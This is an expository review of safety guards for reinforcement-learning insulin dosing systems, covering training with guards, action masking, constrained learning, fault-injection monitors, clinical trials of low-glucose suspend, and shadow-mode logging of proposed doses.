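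How a program records blocked doses can add to the problem. Many algorithms estimate the value of a dose from records of the situation, the dose and the reward. Suppose the policy proposes 3 units, the guard delivers 0.5, and glucose settles at 110 mg/dL. If the record contains the proposed dose, the algorithm links 3 units to a good outcome. This is correct while the guard is on, because proposing 3 units does lead to 110 mg/dL, but once the guard is off, the same estimate gives a high value to an overdose.

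### Making blocked doses count

One remedy is to charge the policy for each intervention:

training reward = reward − κ × |proposed dose − delivered dose|

The constant κ sets the penalty for proposing a dose the guard would block. The policy then learns to propose doses the guard would allow, and if the guard blocks harmless doses, the policy learns to avoid those too. If κ is very high, the policy may stay so far from the guard's limits that glucose runs high.

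A designer can also record the delivered dose. If the policy proposes 3 units and the guard reduces the dose to 0.5, the record links the good outcome to 0.5 units, which is correct with or without the guard. But the record has no outcome for 3 units, so the network may overrate that dose, as in offline learning. Recording the delivered dose also causes a problem for PPO, because its update uses the probability with which the policy chose the recorded dose, and the policy chose 3 units, not 0.5.

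None of the studies discussed here tests whether either remedy produces an insulin policy that is safe on its own. Lops and colleagues report no run of the finished policy with the guard off, and neither do Huang and colleagues or *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*. The best evidence comes from outside medicine, in the docking experiments where success fell from 92% to 34% without the guard. Insulin policies may not show the same drop, but nothing in these papers rules it out.

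Even with its guard on, the policy of Lops and colleagues left ten virtual adults below 70 mg/dL for 5.3% of the time, or 76 minutes a day. One adult was below that level 20.7% of the time. Stopping insulin at 90 mg/dL didn't prevent this, presumably because the pump had already delivered too much. The order of the rules may also matter, and the paper doesn't specify which takes precedence. If the limit on rate changes applies to the suspension too, a pump running at 0.15 units per minute needs five steps to stop and delivers another 0.9 units before it does.

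There are two reasons to treat these results with caution. The policy trained for only 16 simulated days, compared with 48 years for the policies of Kwon and colleagues. The insulin totals are also odd, because the same patients had higher average glucose with the policy, which gave them 49.6 units a day, than with a PID controller, which gave them 20.7.

A second version mixed the policy's dose with advice from a small language model, behind the same guard. Time in range rose from 71.8% to 86.0%, and time below range fell to 2.4%. A formula, 0.05 × (glucose − 100) plus noise, generated the language model's training examples, so the model was imitating a simple dosing rule. Replacing the language model with the formula would show whether the model added anything.

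### Masking invalid doses

*Action masking* removes forbidden doses before the policy chooses one. The network scores each dose on a list, and the program converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose three doses have scores of 1, 2 and 4, which give probabilities of 4%, 11% and 84%. If the mask forbids the third dose, the program sets its score to minus infinity, and the probabilities of the other two rise to 27% and 73%.

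The policy never proposes a masked dose, so masking creates no difference between proposed and delivered doses. But training doesn't teach the policy that the third dose was dangerous, so if someone removes the mask, the probability of choosing that dose returns to 84%.

*Safety-Aware Deep-RL for Automated Insulin Delivery* (Lops, Manfredi and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to PPO. Below 90 mg/dL, the mask allows only a zero dose. That dose has a probability of 100% whatever the scores are, so decisions at those readings do not train the policy. Above 160 mg/dL, the mask allows only the last few doses on the list, presumably the largest. It can therefore force insulin as well as block it, and it does not account for insulin on board.

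| Average time in range | Masked PPO | Standard PPO | PPO with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 96.4% | 92.7% | 95.6% |
| Adolescents | 96.9% | 87.4% | 68.3% |
| Children | 54.4% | 38.5% | 37.7% |

The mask seems to have helped different age groups in different ways. Adults and adolescents received less insulin than under standard PPO and had higher average glucose, which is consistent with the mask blocking doses. Children received 4.35 units a day instead of 2.79, and their average glucose fell from 298 to 189 mg/dL. This improvement probably came from the rule that forces insulin.

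The results don't include time below range. In adults, PPO with memory had a slightly lower average risk index than masked PPO (1.38 versus 1.55). Lops, Manfredi and colleagues (2025) report in *A Safety Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning Technique for Automated Insulin Delivery* that the method avoided emergency boluses in adults and adolescents, but they don't claim this for children.

### Limits in the training objective

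Baldisseri, Lops and colleagues, in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Type 1 Diabetes*, compare two ways to build limits into training. Their *Lagrangian* controller has a budget for each kind of unwanted event. Glucose may be below 90 mg/dL for 5% of the time and above 140 for 20%, and there is a smaller allowance for exceeding an IOB limit of 6 units by day and 3 at night. As with PPO-Lag, the penalty for exceeding a limit grows until the policy complies. Each budget has its own penalty weight λ, which the program updates after every simulated run:

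new λ = λ + step size × (measured share − budget)

At best, this makes the average over many runs meet the budget. It doesn't limit any single dose, and the average can look acceptable even when one patient has long periods of low blood glucose.

The other controller, BLAC, uses the barrier function h = glucose − 90 and allows h to shrink by at most a set fraction each minute. If that fraction is 10% and glucose is 100 mg/dL, glucose may fall by at most 1 mg/dL in the next minute. A matching condition covers the upper limit of 140 mg/dL. A further term, the *Lyapunov* term, requires a learned estimate of future distance from 120 mg/dL to keep shrinking.

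A barrier that leaves out active insulin, as BLAC's does, barely constrains the current dose, because insulin acts too slowly to change glucose within a minute. The Lyapunov condition covers a longer horizon and probably constrains the dose more. BLAC enforces its conditions through penalties in training, so the theory guarantees only that they hold on average, with a slack that grows with the prediction model's error.

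The table gives averages for ten virtual adults. The range is narrower than the usual 70 to 180 mg/dL.

| Controller | 90–140 mg/dL | Below 90 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Yale insulin protocol | 27.5% | 12.4% |
| Learned, no safety limits | 42.7% | 15.6% |
| Lagrangian | 39.0% | 7.5% |
| BLAC | 40.1% | 3.6% |

Both constrained controllers cut low glucose substantially while reducing time in the target range by only a few percentage points. But the Lagrangian controller still exceeded its 5% budget. In the one patient for whom Baldisseri and colleagues give full figures, it also left glucose above 140 mg/dL for 45% of the time, more than twice the budget for high glucose. The Yale protocol is a weak reference for an insulin pump because hospitals use it for intravenous insulin.

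Some of the safety may also come from a guard. Baldisseri and colleagues credit a "runtime projector" with keeping each step of the Lagrangian controller safe, but they don't define its rule or report results without it.

### Testing the settings before use

Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment* describes a method that can decline to return a policy. A *Seldonian* algorithm returns a result only if the result passes a statistical safety test. Here it chooses the settings of a bolus calculator:

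dose = carbohydrate / CR + (glucose − target) / CF

CR is the grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and CF is the fall in glucose per unit. A doctor proposes a range for each, in this example 5 to 15 for CR and 15 to 25 for CF. The algorithm uses half the recorded days to find a smaller range that it predicts will improve glucose control. It uses the other half to test, with 95% confidence, whether this smaller range scores at least as well on low glucose as the doctor's range. If the test fails, the algorithm returns nothing and the original range stays in use.

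In 100 trials with one virtual adult, the algorithm never returned a range that broke the safety condition. The same search without the test sometimes did, even with 100 days of data. The test makes the algorithm cautious, so although it first returned acceptable ranges after about 15 days of data, it needed about 1,000 days to return one every time.

The guarantee is relative to the starting range, which was dangerous in this example. In the published code, the penalty grows with the fifth power of the distance below 108 mg/dL, and the starting range scored an average of −5.4, about the same as a patient held at a constant 57 mg/dL. Runs that ended above 350 mg/dL also receive the worst score, so lows may not account for all of that average. A new range could pass the test and still cause many severe lows. The calculator also ignores insulin on board, and the method doesn't check individual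 doses.

| Method | What checks a dose after training | What the method promises |
|---|---|---|
| Training behind a guard | The guard, if it is still on | Whatever the guard's rules cover |
| Maskable PPO | The mask, if it is still on | No insulin when the sensor reads below 90 mg/dL |
| Lagrangian | Nothing in the method itself | Average time outside the limits stays within budget, if training succeeds |
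| BLAC | Nothing in the method itself | One-minute conditions hold on average, within model error |
| Seldonian | Nothing | With 95% confidence, lows no worse on average than under the starting range |

### A learned limit on insulin on board

In *Long-Term Adaptation of Closed-Loop Glucose Regulation Via Reinforcement Learning Tools*, Serafini, Rosales and Garelli use learning to adjust the guard itself. Their conventional controller has a SAFE layer that scales down the dose to keep estimated insulin on board under a limit. A learned policy adjusts that limit once a week, by up to 10% in either direction.

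The policy uses *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation. The situation is defined by the shares of time with low and high glucose in the past week. The reward is −2 if glucose is low more than 2.5% of the time, −1 if lows are within that limit but glucose is high more than 20% of the time, and +10 otherwise. To save computing time, each "week" is a single 10-hour simulation with one meal.

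Serafini and colleagues tested the policy over 16 such weeks while insulin sensitivity varied at random by up to 20%. They compared it with a simple rule that lowers the limit by 5% after too many lows and raises it by 5% after too much high glucose.

| | Simple rule | Learned limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with no time below 70 mg/dL | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Average time below 70 mg/dL | 1.9% | 1.5% |
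| Average time above 180 mg/dL | 9.3% | 14.4% |
| Adult 07, below 70 mg/dL | 1.5% | 9.3% |
| Adult 07, below 54 mg/dL | 0% | 2.9% |

The learned limit eliminated lows in most patients, but adult 07 had six times as much low glucose as under the simple rule. High glucose increased in the other nine adults, reaching 77% of one simulated week in adult 03. Serafini and colleagues attribute the increase to a reward that prioritizes avoiding lows, and note that all ten patients share one policy, which may miss individual differences.

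The policy also observes only last week's results, not the current limit. The paper states no maximum for the limit, and ten increases of 10% would multiply it by 2.6. A fixed IOB limit constrains a bad policy because learning can't change it, so making the limit learned removes that protection unless the system also enforces a second, fixed limit.

### One false reading, two failures

Most guards also use some of the same data as the policy they check. Suppose the invented patient's true glucose is 70 mg/dL and steady, with no excess insulin, but the sensor reads 150. The policy behaves like a standard correction formula with a target of 100, and the guard is a low-glucose suspend that stops basal insulin for an hour when the sensor reads 70 mg/dL or below.

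| | Sensor reads 70 | Sensor reads 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Dose the policy proposes | 0 units | 1 unit |
| Basal insulin the suspend withholds | 1 unit | 0 units |
| Where glucose settles | 120 mg/dL | 20 mg/dL |

Half of the 100 mg/dL difference comes from the policy's extra dose and half from the missing suspension. The suspension doesn't help later either, because with the sensor reading 80 mg/dL too high, it would trigger only at a true glucose of −10 mg/dL. Predictive suspension also fails because it forecasts a steady 150 mg/dL.

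Guards that can force insulin are worse when the sensor reads too high. If true glucose is 85 mg/dL and the sensor reads 165, the mask of Lops and colleagues forces the policy to give insulin, even if the policy scores withholding it highest.

An IOB limit still works, because it relies on the pump's record of past doses. A loose limit of 5 units would let the full 1-unit correction through. The tighter limit that Bertachi and colleagues derive from the basal profile leaves room for only about 0.8 units by day and 0.3 at night. Glucose would then settle at about 30 mg/dL by day or 55 mg/dL at night instead of 20, which is still dangerous.

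### Missing meals and wrong settings

When a user eats without announcing the meal, the sensor readings are correct, but the meal is missing from the inputs to both the policy and a forecasting guard. The policy doses only once glucose is rising, and the guard may then withhold part of the dose because its forecast leaves out the meal. Glucose can later fall too low if the late doses are still acting after the meal has been absorbed.

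Wrong settings can make a guard fail without any visible conflict between the guard and the policy. Suppose someone programs the invented patient's basal rate as 1.3 units per hour instead of 1.0. A policy that scales its doses to the basal rate, as Fox and colleagues' policy does, now proposes 30% more insulin. An IOB limit based on the basal profile also rises by 30%, so the guard intervenes no more often than before, and someone reading the log could take the low intervention rate as a sign that the doses are safe.

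### Injecting faults on purpose

Researchers can measure how well a guard handles faults by introducing faults in a simulator. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) did this with OpenAPS, an open-source insulin controller, and with a basal-bolus controller, both conventional rather than learned. The faults set variables inside the controller to zero, froze them, pushed them to their minimum or maximum, or added errors. The researchers ran 8,820 simulations on each of two simulators, and each run lasted about 12 hours without meals.

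OpenAPS has its own dose limits, but 33.9% of its runs still became hazardous, judged by a high and rising risk index. The share ranged from 6.7% to 92.4% between patients. Two of the most harmful faults set the infusion rate or the controller's glucose value to the maximum. On average about three hours passed between the fault and the hazard, which leaves a monitor time to act. (In 7.1% of the hazardous runs, the hazard came before the fault, so the fault wasn't to blame.)

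Zhou and colleagues then placed a monitor between the controller and the pump. It has 12 rules about glucose, IOB and their trends. One forbids increasing insulin when glucose is below target and falling while IOB is high and rising. The program learns the thresholds for each patient from runs with faults. The monitor stops delivery when a rule detects too much insulin, and gives a fixed maximum dose when a rule detects too little.

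The table compares this monitor with three others. Detection figures are for OpenAPS.

| Monitor | Hazards missed | False alarms, share of safe samples | False alarms, share of safe runs | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with learned thresholds | Under 1% | 1% | 12% | 54.0% | 8 |
| Decision tree | Under 1% | 8% | 56% | 40.3% | 227 |
| Neural network | 3% | 5% | 25% | 39.0% | 177 |
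| Model-based forecast | 33% | 2% | Not reported | 4.3% | 123 |

The best monitor missed almost no hazards but prevented only about half of them. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to the pump, which can't remove insulin. Early warning also mattered. The best monitor raised its alarm about two hours before the hazard, at least 1.6 hours earlier than the model-based monitor.

A false-alarm rate of 1% per sample meant 12% of safe half-day runs had a false alarm, and each one can trigger an unnecessary stop or a maximum dose.

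The monitors' accuracy depended on the patient and the simulator. One based on general medical guidelines raised false alarms on 2% of safe samples in the first simulator and 99% in the second. In the three patients for whom the paper compares thresholds, the best monitor missed 0 to 2% of hazards with each patient's own thresholds and 21 to 28% with thresholds learned from other patients. The tests used the same kinds of fault as the training, so they don't show how the monitor would perform on unfamiliar kinds.

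*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) describes a more elaborate guard. A neural network forecasts the patient's state, and its training penalizes physically unrealistic changes. If the forecast enters a dangerous region, a planner searches for a safe path back to target and computes the doses to follow it. The guard prevented 92.8% of hazards without causing new ones, compared with 50.9% for a method based only on rules and 52.7% for one based only on data. Zhou and colleagues recommend placing it inside the pump, where a fault in the controller's software is less likely to affect it.

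Both monitors depend on correct sensor readings, or on another program to remove the bad ones first. In the 2021 tests, a fault could set the controller's glucose value to the maximum while the monitor still received the true reading. A faulty sensor would give the controller and the monitor the same wrong number, and the monitor could then make things worse. One of its rules forbids stopping insulin when glucose is above target and IOB is low. If the patient's true glucose is 70 mg/dL but the sensor reads 150, and the controller stops the pump for some other reason, the monitor would treat this as too little insulin and order the maximum dose.

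A separate check on the sensor can catch some of these faults. The guideline-based monitor rejects a rise of more than 3 mg/dL between samples, so it would flag a sudden jump of 80 mg/dL. But a sensor that drifts upwards by 1 mg/dL per reading would reach the same error in under seven hours without breaking that rule.

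## Trials in people and evidence from marketed systems

Most human trials of guards used pumps with no learned policy. The patient's programmed basal rate and calculated meal boluses set the doses, and the guard only interrupted them. These trials measure what a guard adds to ordinary therapy. Far fewer people have used a learned controller, and they always had some other safeguard in place.

### Low-glucose suspend on an ordinary pump

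Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, report ASPIRE In-Home, a three-month trial in 247 people with type 1 diabetes. They randomly assigned 121 people to a pump that stopped insulin for up to two hours when the sensor read 70 mg/dL or less, and the other 126 to a pump without this feature. Participants had to have had at least two night-time lows during a two-week run-in period before the trial. Medtronic, which makes the pumps, paid for the trial and employed three of the authors.

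A night-time low counted only if the sensor read 65 mg/dL or less for more than 20 minutes and nobody used the pump's controls around that time. The main outcome combined how far the reading fell below 65 mg/dL with how many minutes it stayed there, so half an hour at 55 mg/dL would score 10 × 30 = 300.

| | Without suspend | With suspend |
|---|---|---|
| Average score per night-time low | 1,568 | 980 |
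| Night-time lows per week | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Night, below 70 mg/dL | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Night, below 50 mg/dL | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Day and night, below 70 mg/dL | 8.1% | 5.3% |

The paper's main result is a 37.5% reduction in the score per low. Lows also became rarer, so the weekly total fell by 57%, from about 3,450 to 1,470.

The guard had its largest relative effect on the deepest lows. Night-time readings below 50 mg/dL fell by 57%, and those between 60 and 70 mg/dL fell by 27%. This fits how suspension works, since it acts too late to prevent most lows but can keep them from getting deeper.

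The drop in the number of lows is harder to explain, because the pump stops delivering insulin only 5 mg/dL above the level that defines a low. Bergenstal and colleagues suggest that avoiding one low may preserve the body's defences against the next. The definition probably accounts for some of the drop too, because a low that suspension shortens from 30 minutes to 15 no longer counts.

Even with the guard, participants spent 76 minutes a day below 70 mg/dL, more than the consensus limit of about 58. The trial also selected people prone to lows and counted only lows that nobody responded to on the pump. A guard can help most in those conditions, so people with fewer lows would probably gain less.

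### What suspension cost

The pump suspended insulin about twice a day, for 25.5 minutes on average. For the hypothetical patient from the earlier sections, these suspensions would withhold about 0.9 of her 45 daily units. More than half of the suspensions lasted under five minutes, presumably because wearers answered the alarm and restarted the pump. The measured benefit therefore includes the effects of anything they did next, such as eating.

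The pump also stopped for the full two hours on 1,438 nights or parts of nights with usable data. When insulin resumed, average glucose was 93 mg/dL, but a third of the readings were still below 70. Two hours later the average was 169 mg/dL, with 26% of readings above 200 and 4% below 70. Bergenstal and colleagues don't know who ate in between, so they can't separate the effect of the missing insulin from the effect of a snack.

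A comparison with the control group gives a better estimate of how much the guard raises glucose after a low. Four hours after a night-time low began, average glucose was 162 mg/dL with the guard and 140 mg/dL without it.

This rebound did not show up in glycated hemoglobin (HbA1c), a blood test that reflects average glucose over the previous two or three months. The change in HbA1c differed between the groups by 0.05 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.15). The largest acceptable difference, set in advance, was 0.4 percentage points. However, a rebound this small could hardly have shown up in HbA1c, because an extra 22 mg/dL for four hours after each of 1.5 lows a week raises average glucose by less than 1 mg/dL.

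Nobody in either group developed ketoacidosis, the most serious harm of too little insulin, although the pumps withheld insulin for up to two hours at a time. Morning ketone tests also gave similar results in both groups. This evidence on withholding insulin is limited to 121 people over three months.

Four people, all in the control group, had a severe low, meaning one that led to coma or seizures or required medical help. If the guard had no effect, all four would be in the control group by chance about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence of benefit.

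During one of those severe lows, the sensor never read below 76 mg/dL, so a guard set to stop the pump at 70 would not have triggered. The same readings would have given a learned policy no warning either, which makes this patient's case an example of the shared-sensor problem from the last section.

### Predictive suspension and everyday use

*Utility and precision evidence of technology*, a systematic review, found 11 studies of threshold or predictive suspension, ten of them randomized. They included 1,130 people and lasted from two weeks to a year. Device manufacturers funded five of the trials and provided in-kind support for three more.

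In seven of the eight studies that reported primary results, the main outcome was a measure of low glucose. That is reasonable for a feature meant to prevent lows, but it means that any resulting increase in high glucose appears among the secondary results. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps* concludes that Medtronic's threshold suspension reduces lows but slightly increases high glucose, which matches the rebound in ASPIRE In-Home.

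Pinsker, Castorino and colleagues compared the results of PROLOG, the pivotal trial of Tandem's predictive system Basal-IQ, with data that users uploaded between August 2018 and February 2019 (*Early Real-World Hypoglycemia Outcomes with Use of the Tandem Basal-IQ Technology System*). After three weeks of everyday use, the median user spent 1.0% of the time below 70 mg/dL, or about 14 minutes a day.

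The gap between this 1.0% and the 5.3% in ASPIRE In-Home does not show that predictive suspension works five times better. ASPIRE In-Home recruited people because they had frequent lows, while the Basal-IQ users chose to upload their data. The 1.0% is also a median, while the 5.3% is an average. For example, if five users spend 0.5%, 0.8%, 1%, 3% and 12% of the time low, their median is 1% but their average is about 3.5%.

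Uploaded data also lack a comparison group, so they can't show how many lows the same people would have had without the guard. *Effectiveness of Predicted Low-Glucose Suspend Pump Technology in the Prevention of Hypoglycemia* (Yoo, Kim and Kim) partly addresses this by comparing 40 people before and after they started using predictive suspension on the DIA:CONN G8 pump. This removes differences between people, but not between periods. Someone who turns the feature on after a month with unusually many lows will probably have fewer the next month even if the feature has no effect.

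### A neural network that stands in for a controller

Researchers at the University of Virginia tested what they call a neural-net artificial pancreas. Boris Kovatchev, who directs the university's diabetes technology center, describes the test in UVA School of Medicine's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* as the first clinical trial of a data-driven artificial pancreas.

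The trial protocol, *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), describes the neural network as an implementation of UMPC, the university's own model predictive controller, so it did not learn to dose by trial and error. Three earlier randomized trials had tested UMPC in people. The aim was to get similar doses with less computation, so that the program could eventually run on a small device such as the pump itself.

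According to Veeva's *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, a trial registry entry, 15 people used each algorithm for 18 hours, in random order. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues give the results:

| | Neural network | Original controller |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 86.1% | 87.5% |
| Below 70 mg/dL | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Computation, relative to the original | One-sixth | 1 |

Over 18 hours, the difference in time below range is about one minute per person. The trial therefore supports the claim that the network can replace the controller under these conditions. It provides no evidence that learning made dosing safer, because the network was meant to match an existing controller and did slightly worse on both measures.

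The trial is also far too small to provide evidence about severe lows. The control group of ASPIRE In-Home had 0.13 severe lows per person per year. The neural-network arm has a total of 270 hours of data, or 0.03 person-years. At that rate, about one such trial in 250 would include a severe low in that arm.

Safety rules outside the two algorithms could also hide a difference between them, since glucose readings reflect only the doses delivered. To rule this out, the researchers would have to compare the doses each algorithm calculated before any such rule was applied.

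Like policies trained on recorded doses, a network that copies a controller can inherit the caution of the doses it learns from. In a situation unlike its training data, however, the network may exceed a limit that a conventional controller would enforce at every step.

### Comparing the network's doses with the original's

A later project came closer to comparing proposed doses directly. AIDANET can dose without meal announcements, and its developers replaced its control algorithm with a very small network. The protocol *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET* (2024) sets out a trial of such a network. The systematic review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes results from a pilot by Pryor and colleagues, in which six adults spent one week on AIDANET and one week on their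 usual commercial system, both at home.

In the week on AIDANET, average glucose was 161 mg/dL, compared with 168 mg/dL on usual care, and participants spent 1.6% of the time below 70 mg/dL. When they announced no meals, time in range was 67.7%. The new network takes up 11 kilobytes, about 300 times smaller than the previous version.

The researchers also compared the network's small automatic boluses with those the original algorithm would have given. In 99% of cases, the two differed by less than 0.0317 units. A single difference of that size is harmless because it changes the invented patient's glucose by about 1.6 mg/dL.

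The comparison leaves out how the differences add up over time. If the system gives a dose every five minutes and the network's dose is 0.03 units too high each time, the excess reaches 1.4 units after four hours, enough to lower the invented patient's glucose by about 72 mg/dL. If the errors fall equally on both sides of zero, they mostly cancel. The total difference over each four-hour period would show whether the errors accumulate or cancel.

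The remaining 1% also matters because, at one dose every five minutes, it amounts to about three doses a day, and one of them could be a very large error.

When glucose was below 70 mg/dL, the two algorithms never differed. The network may have learned to give no insulin at low glucose, or a fixed rule may have set both doses to zero whatever the network proposed. Researchers could tell which from a log of the network's output before any such rule was applied.

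### A network that doses for meals

In another design, a learned component handles one part of the task and a conventional controller does the rest. In *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023) used a neural network to detect unannounced meals and dose for them. In a randomized crossover trial, they compared this system with a hybrid model predictive controller over the four hours after a meal.

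The network detected 83.3% of meals, on average 25.9 minutes after they began. Its false discovery rate was 16.6%, so about one in six detections was not a meal. If the same rates held at home for someone who eats three meals a day, the network would detect an average of 2.5 meals a day and report a false one about every other day.

As in the earlier examples, suspending basal insulin offsets only part of a bolus given for food the person has not eaten. A designer can limit the harm by giving only part of the estimated dose or by capping the dose according to IOB. The system's safety therefore depends both on how often the network is wrong and on how the designer turns a detection into a dose.

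### Reinforcement learning on a hospital ward

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested a policy that did use reinforcement learning. It recommended doses for patients with type 2 diabetes who received insulin by injection in a Shanghai hospital. A physician reviewed the recommendations twice a day and could reject any of them.

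The researchers trained the policy on records of 12,981 hospital patients. They first trained a network to predict how a patient's glucose responds to insulin, then trained the policy on that network instead of people. Training also penalized the policy for departing from the doses clinicians had given, much like the offline methods in the earlier section on recorded doses.

That penalty probably accounts for much of the policy's caution, because the reward is −1 for any glucose level below 70 mg/dL, whether 69 or 30. By the published formula, the reward also reaches −1 at about 219 mg/dL, so a lethal low is penalized no more than a reading of 220.

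The policy could choose doses from 1 to 40 units. The upper limit is loose, although people with type 2 diabetes often need more insulin than the invented patient. The lower limit may matter more because the range, as described, doesn't include zero, so the physician or another part of the system would have to decide when to skip a dose.

Sixteen patients took part, each for up to five days.

| | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
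|---|---|---|
| Average finger-prick glucose | 200 mg/dL | 155 mg/dL |
| Time in range | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Below 70 mg/dL | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 37.5% | 13.6% |

These are good results, but the trial had no control group. The patients were in hospital with standard meals, and doctors would have adjusted their insulin anyway. Wang and colleagues calculated the trial's size from the drop in glucose that clinicians usually achieve, 2.5 mmol/L (45 mg/dL) from a starting level of about 11. Average glucose in the trial fell by the same amount, from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. The policy may have matched ordinary care and saved doctors some work, but there is no evidence here that it did better.

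No patient had a severe low, but with only 16 patients, that result is still compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate of about one in six.

### The physician as guard

Physicians adopted 90.2% of the policy's recommendations, so as a human guard they intervened on 9.8%. The safety of the trial may depend heavily on those interventions. If the patients averaged three doses a day for five days, the policy made 240 recommendations and physicians rejected about 24. Those 24 could have been trivial disagreements, or a few could have been overdoses. A table of each rejected dose beside the dose the physician gave instead would show which.

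An earlier stage of the same project shows why the rate alone is hard to interpret. Endocrinologists reviewed 40 of the policy's plans at the bedside, then repeated the review at least two weeks later. They were willing to adopt 77.5% of the plans on the second review, a higher share than on the first. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to growing trust in the system.

If the second review covered the same plans, as the description suggests, the guard had become more lenient while the doses stayed the same. A human reviewer may reject fewer doses simply because the last 50 were fine, which a software guard with fixed rules would not do.

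Human review also can't transfer to a pump, because a physician can check a few injections a day but not 288 pump decisions. A similar policy on a pump would need automatic rules in place of the physician, and the ward trial provides no evidence about how the policy would perform with those rules in place.

### Systems on the market

Al-Dhaleai and colleagues compare four commercial systems: MiniMed 780G, Control-IQ, Omnipod 5 and CamAPS FX. They describe machine learning as the newest direction in the field and list safety validation among its remaining barriers. Both algorithms in the neural-network trial were investigational devices.

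Evidence from marketed systems concerns conventional controllers, but it is relevant to what guards do. The review cites an analysis that combined 28 randomized trials. MiniMed 780G had the highest time in range, ahead of Control-IQ. All the systems reduced time below range, and their rates of severe lows and ketoacidosis were similar.

The similar rates could mean that the guards on all these systems work about equally well, or that severe lows are too rare for the trials to show a difference. Suppose one system has 0.13 severe lows per person per year and another has half as many. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 360 person-years on each system. ASPIRE In-Home had about 30 person-years in each group.

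Al-Dhaleai and colleagues also cite a randomized crossover trial in which time in range was 74.4% with model predictive control and 63.7% with PID control. Model predictive control mainly reduced high glucose, as time below 70 mg/dL did not differ significantly.

This pattern could arise if guards prevented most lows under both algorithms and the algorithms differed in how well they handled high glucose. Designers also tune the algorithms themselves to avoid lows, which would produce the same pattern. A trial arm without guards could separate these explanations.

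### Why the guard stays on

None of these trials tested a learned policy without a safeguard, so one arm of the four-arm comparison is still missing. ASPIRE In-Home tested ordinary therapy with and without a guard. Researchers have also compared two guarded systems by randomly assigning 109 experienced users to either Tandem's full Control-IQ system, which uses a conventional controller, or Basal-IQ, which only suspends insulin. The neural-network trial compared a learned controller with a conventional one.

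Field data show only what happened with the guard on. Data from more users make the measured time below range more precise, but they don't show which doses the policy proposed.

In 2013, when the FDA was still reviewing the guard, researchers could justify leaving it off in half the pumps because pump therapy without it was the accepted treatment. Testing a learned policy without a guard would instead expose participants to a risk that no current treatment requires, mainly to answer a question about attribution.

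A trial could vary the strength of the guard instead of removing it. ASPIRE In-Home allowed suspension thresholds from 70 to 90 mg/dL, and a researcher could randomly assign people to 70 or 80. Moving the threshold from 80 to 70 should noticeably increase episodes of low glucose if the policy regularly proposes insulin at 75 mg/dL, but should have little effect if it proposes none at that level.

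ASPIRE In-Home can't provide this comparison because 97% of its suspensions occurred at a setting of 70. The method measures only the effect of a small change within the accepted range, and a policy that is safe with a threshold of 70 could still be dangerous with no threshold.

### Logging doses that nobody receives

In *shadow mode*, a policy runs on a patient's live data and records the dose it would give, while the patient's usual system controls the pump. For example, if the policy proposes 12 units when glucose is 90 mg/dL, it logs that dose but the pump does not deliver it.

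The main advantage is the amount of data. If 100 people wear such a system for 30 days, the log contains 864,000 proposals. If one proposal in 100,000 is dangerous, the log will contain about nine dangerous proposals. At the rate in the ASPIRE In-Home control group, researchers would expect about one severe low over the same period, and it would not be evidence about a policy that had no control over the pump.

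Wang and colleagues did something similar with hospital records, comparing the policy's answers on 226 past dosing decisions with those of an expert panel. The policy's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians and 0.95 for senior ones. In a separate blinded comparison with the treating physicians' own plans, the experts preferred the policy's plan about 65% of the time.

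However, an average can hide large errors in individual doses. If nine doses differ from the panel's by 0.5 units and a tenth differs by 7.3, the average error is also 1.18 units. For judging safety, it is more useful to know how large the biggest errors were, whether those doses were too high or too low, and what the patient's glucose was at the time.

They also found that, in the hospital records, patients whose actual doses were close to the policy's recommendations had better glucose control. This resembles evidence from shadow mode but is weaker. The policy's doses may have been better, but patients with an infection or erratic glucose are also harder to treat, which may have led physicians to depart from the usual dose and may separately explain why those patients did worse.

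Wang and colleagues used *weighted importance sampling* to estimate what would have happened under the policy. The method gives more weight to recorded patients whose doses the policy would probably have chosen. If physicians gave a certain dose in 50% of similar cases and the policy would give it in 90%, that dose multiplies the patient's weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. After ten such doses the weight is about 357, so a few patients can determine the estimate.

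As with offline learning, the records contain no outcome for a dose that nobody gave, and weighting cannot supply one. The log does record when the policy proposed such a dose, which is a good reason to report these proposals separately instead of including them in an estimated average outcome.

In shadow mode, the policy receives a history of glucose and insulin that another controller produced, so it may never reach the situations its own doses would cause, however much data researchers collect. It may also propose the same correction repeatedly, as in the earlier example of the blocked 3-unit doses. Researchers can reduce this repetition by counting a run of similar proposals as one event, then replaying the first dose in a simulator fitted to the patient.

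Logging can continue once the policy controls the pump. For each decision, the system would need to store the sensor reading, the estimated IOB, the proposed dose, the limit each rule would impose and the delivered dose. With every rule's limit stored, even those that did not decide the outcome, reviewers can see which rules were redundant and which were the patient's only protection.

These logs are only as reliable as the sensor. During the severe low in ASPIRE In-Home when the sensor never read below 76 mg/dL, a small dose would have looked reasonable in the log, and the guard would have looked correctly inactive. Researchers could find some of these cases by storing occasional finger-prick measurements with the proposals.
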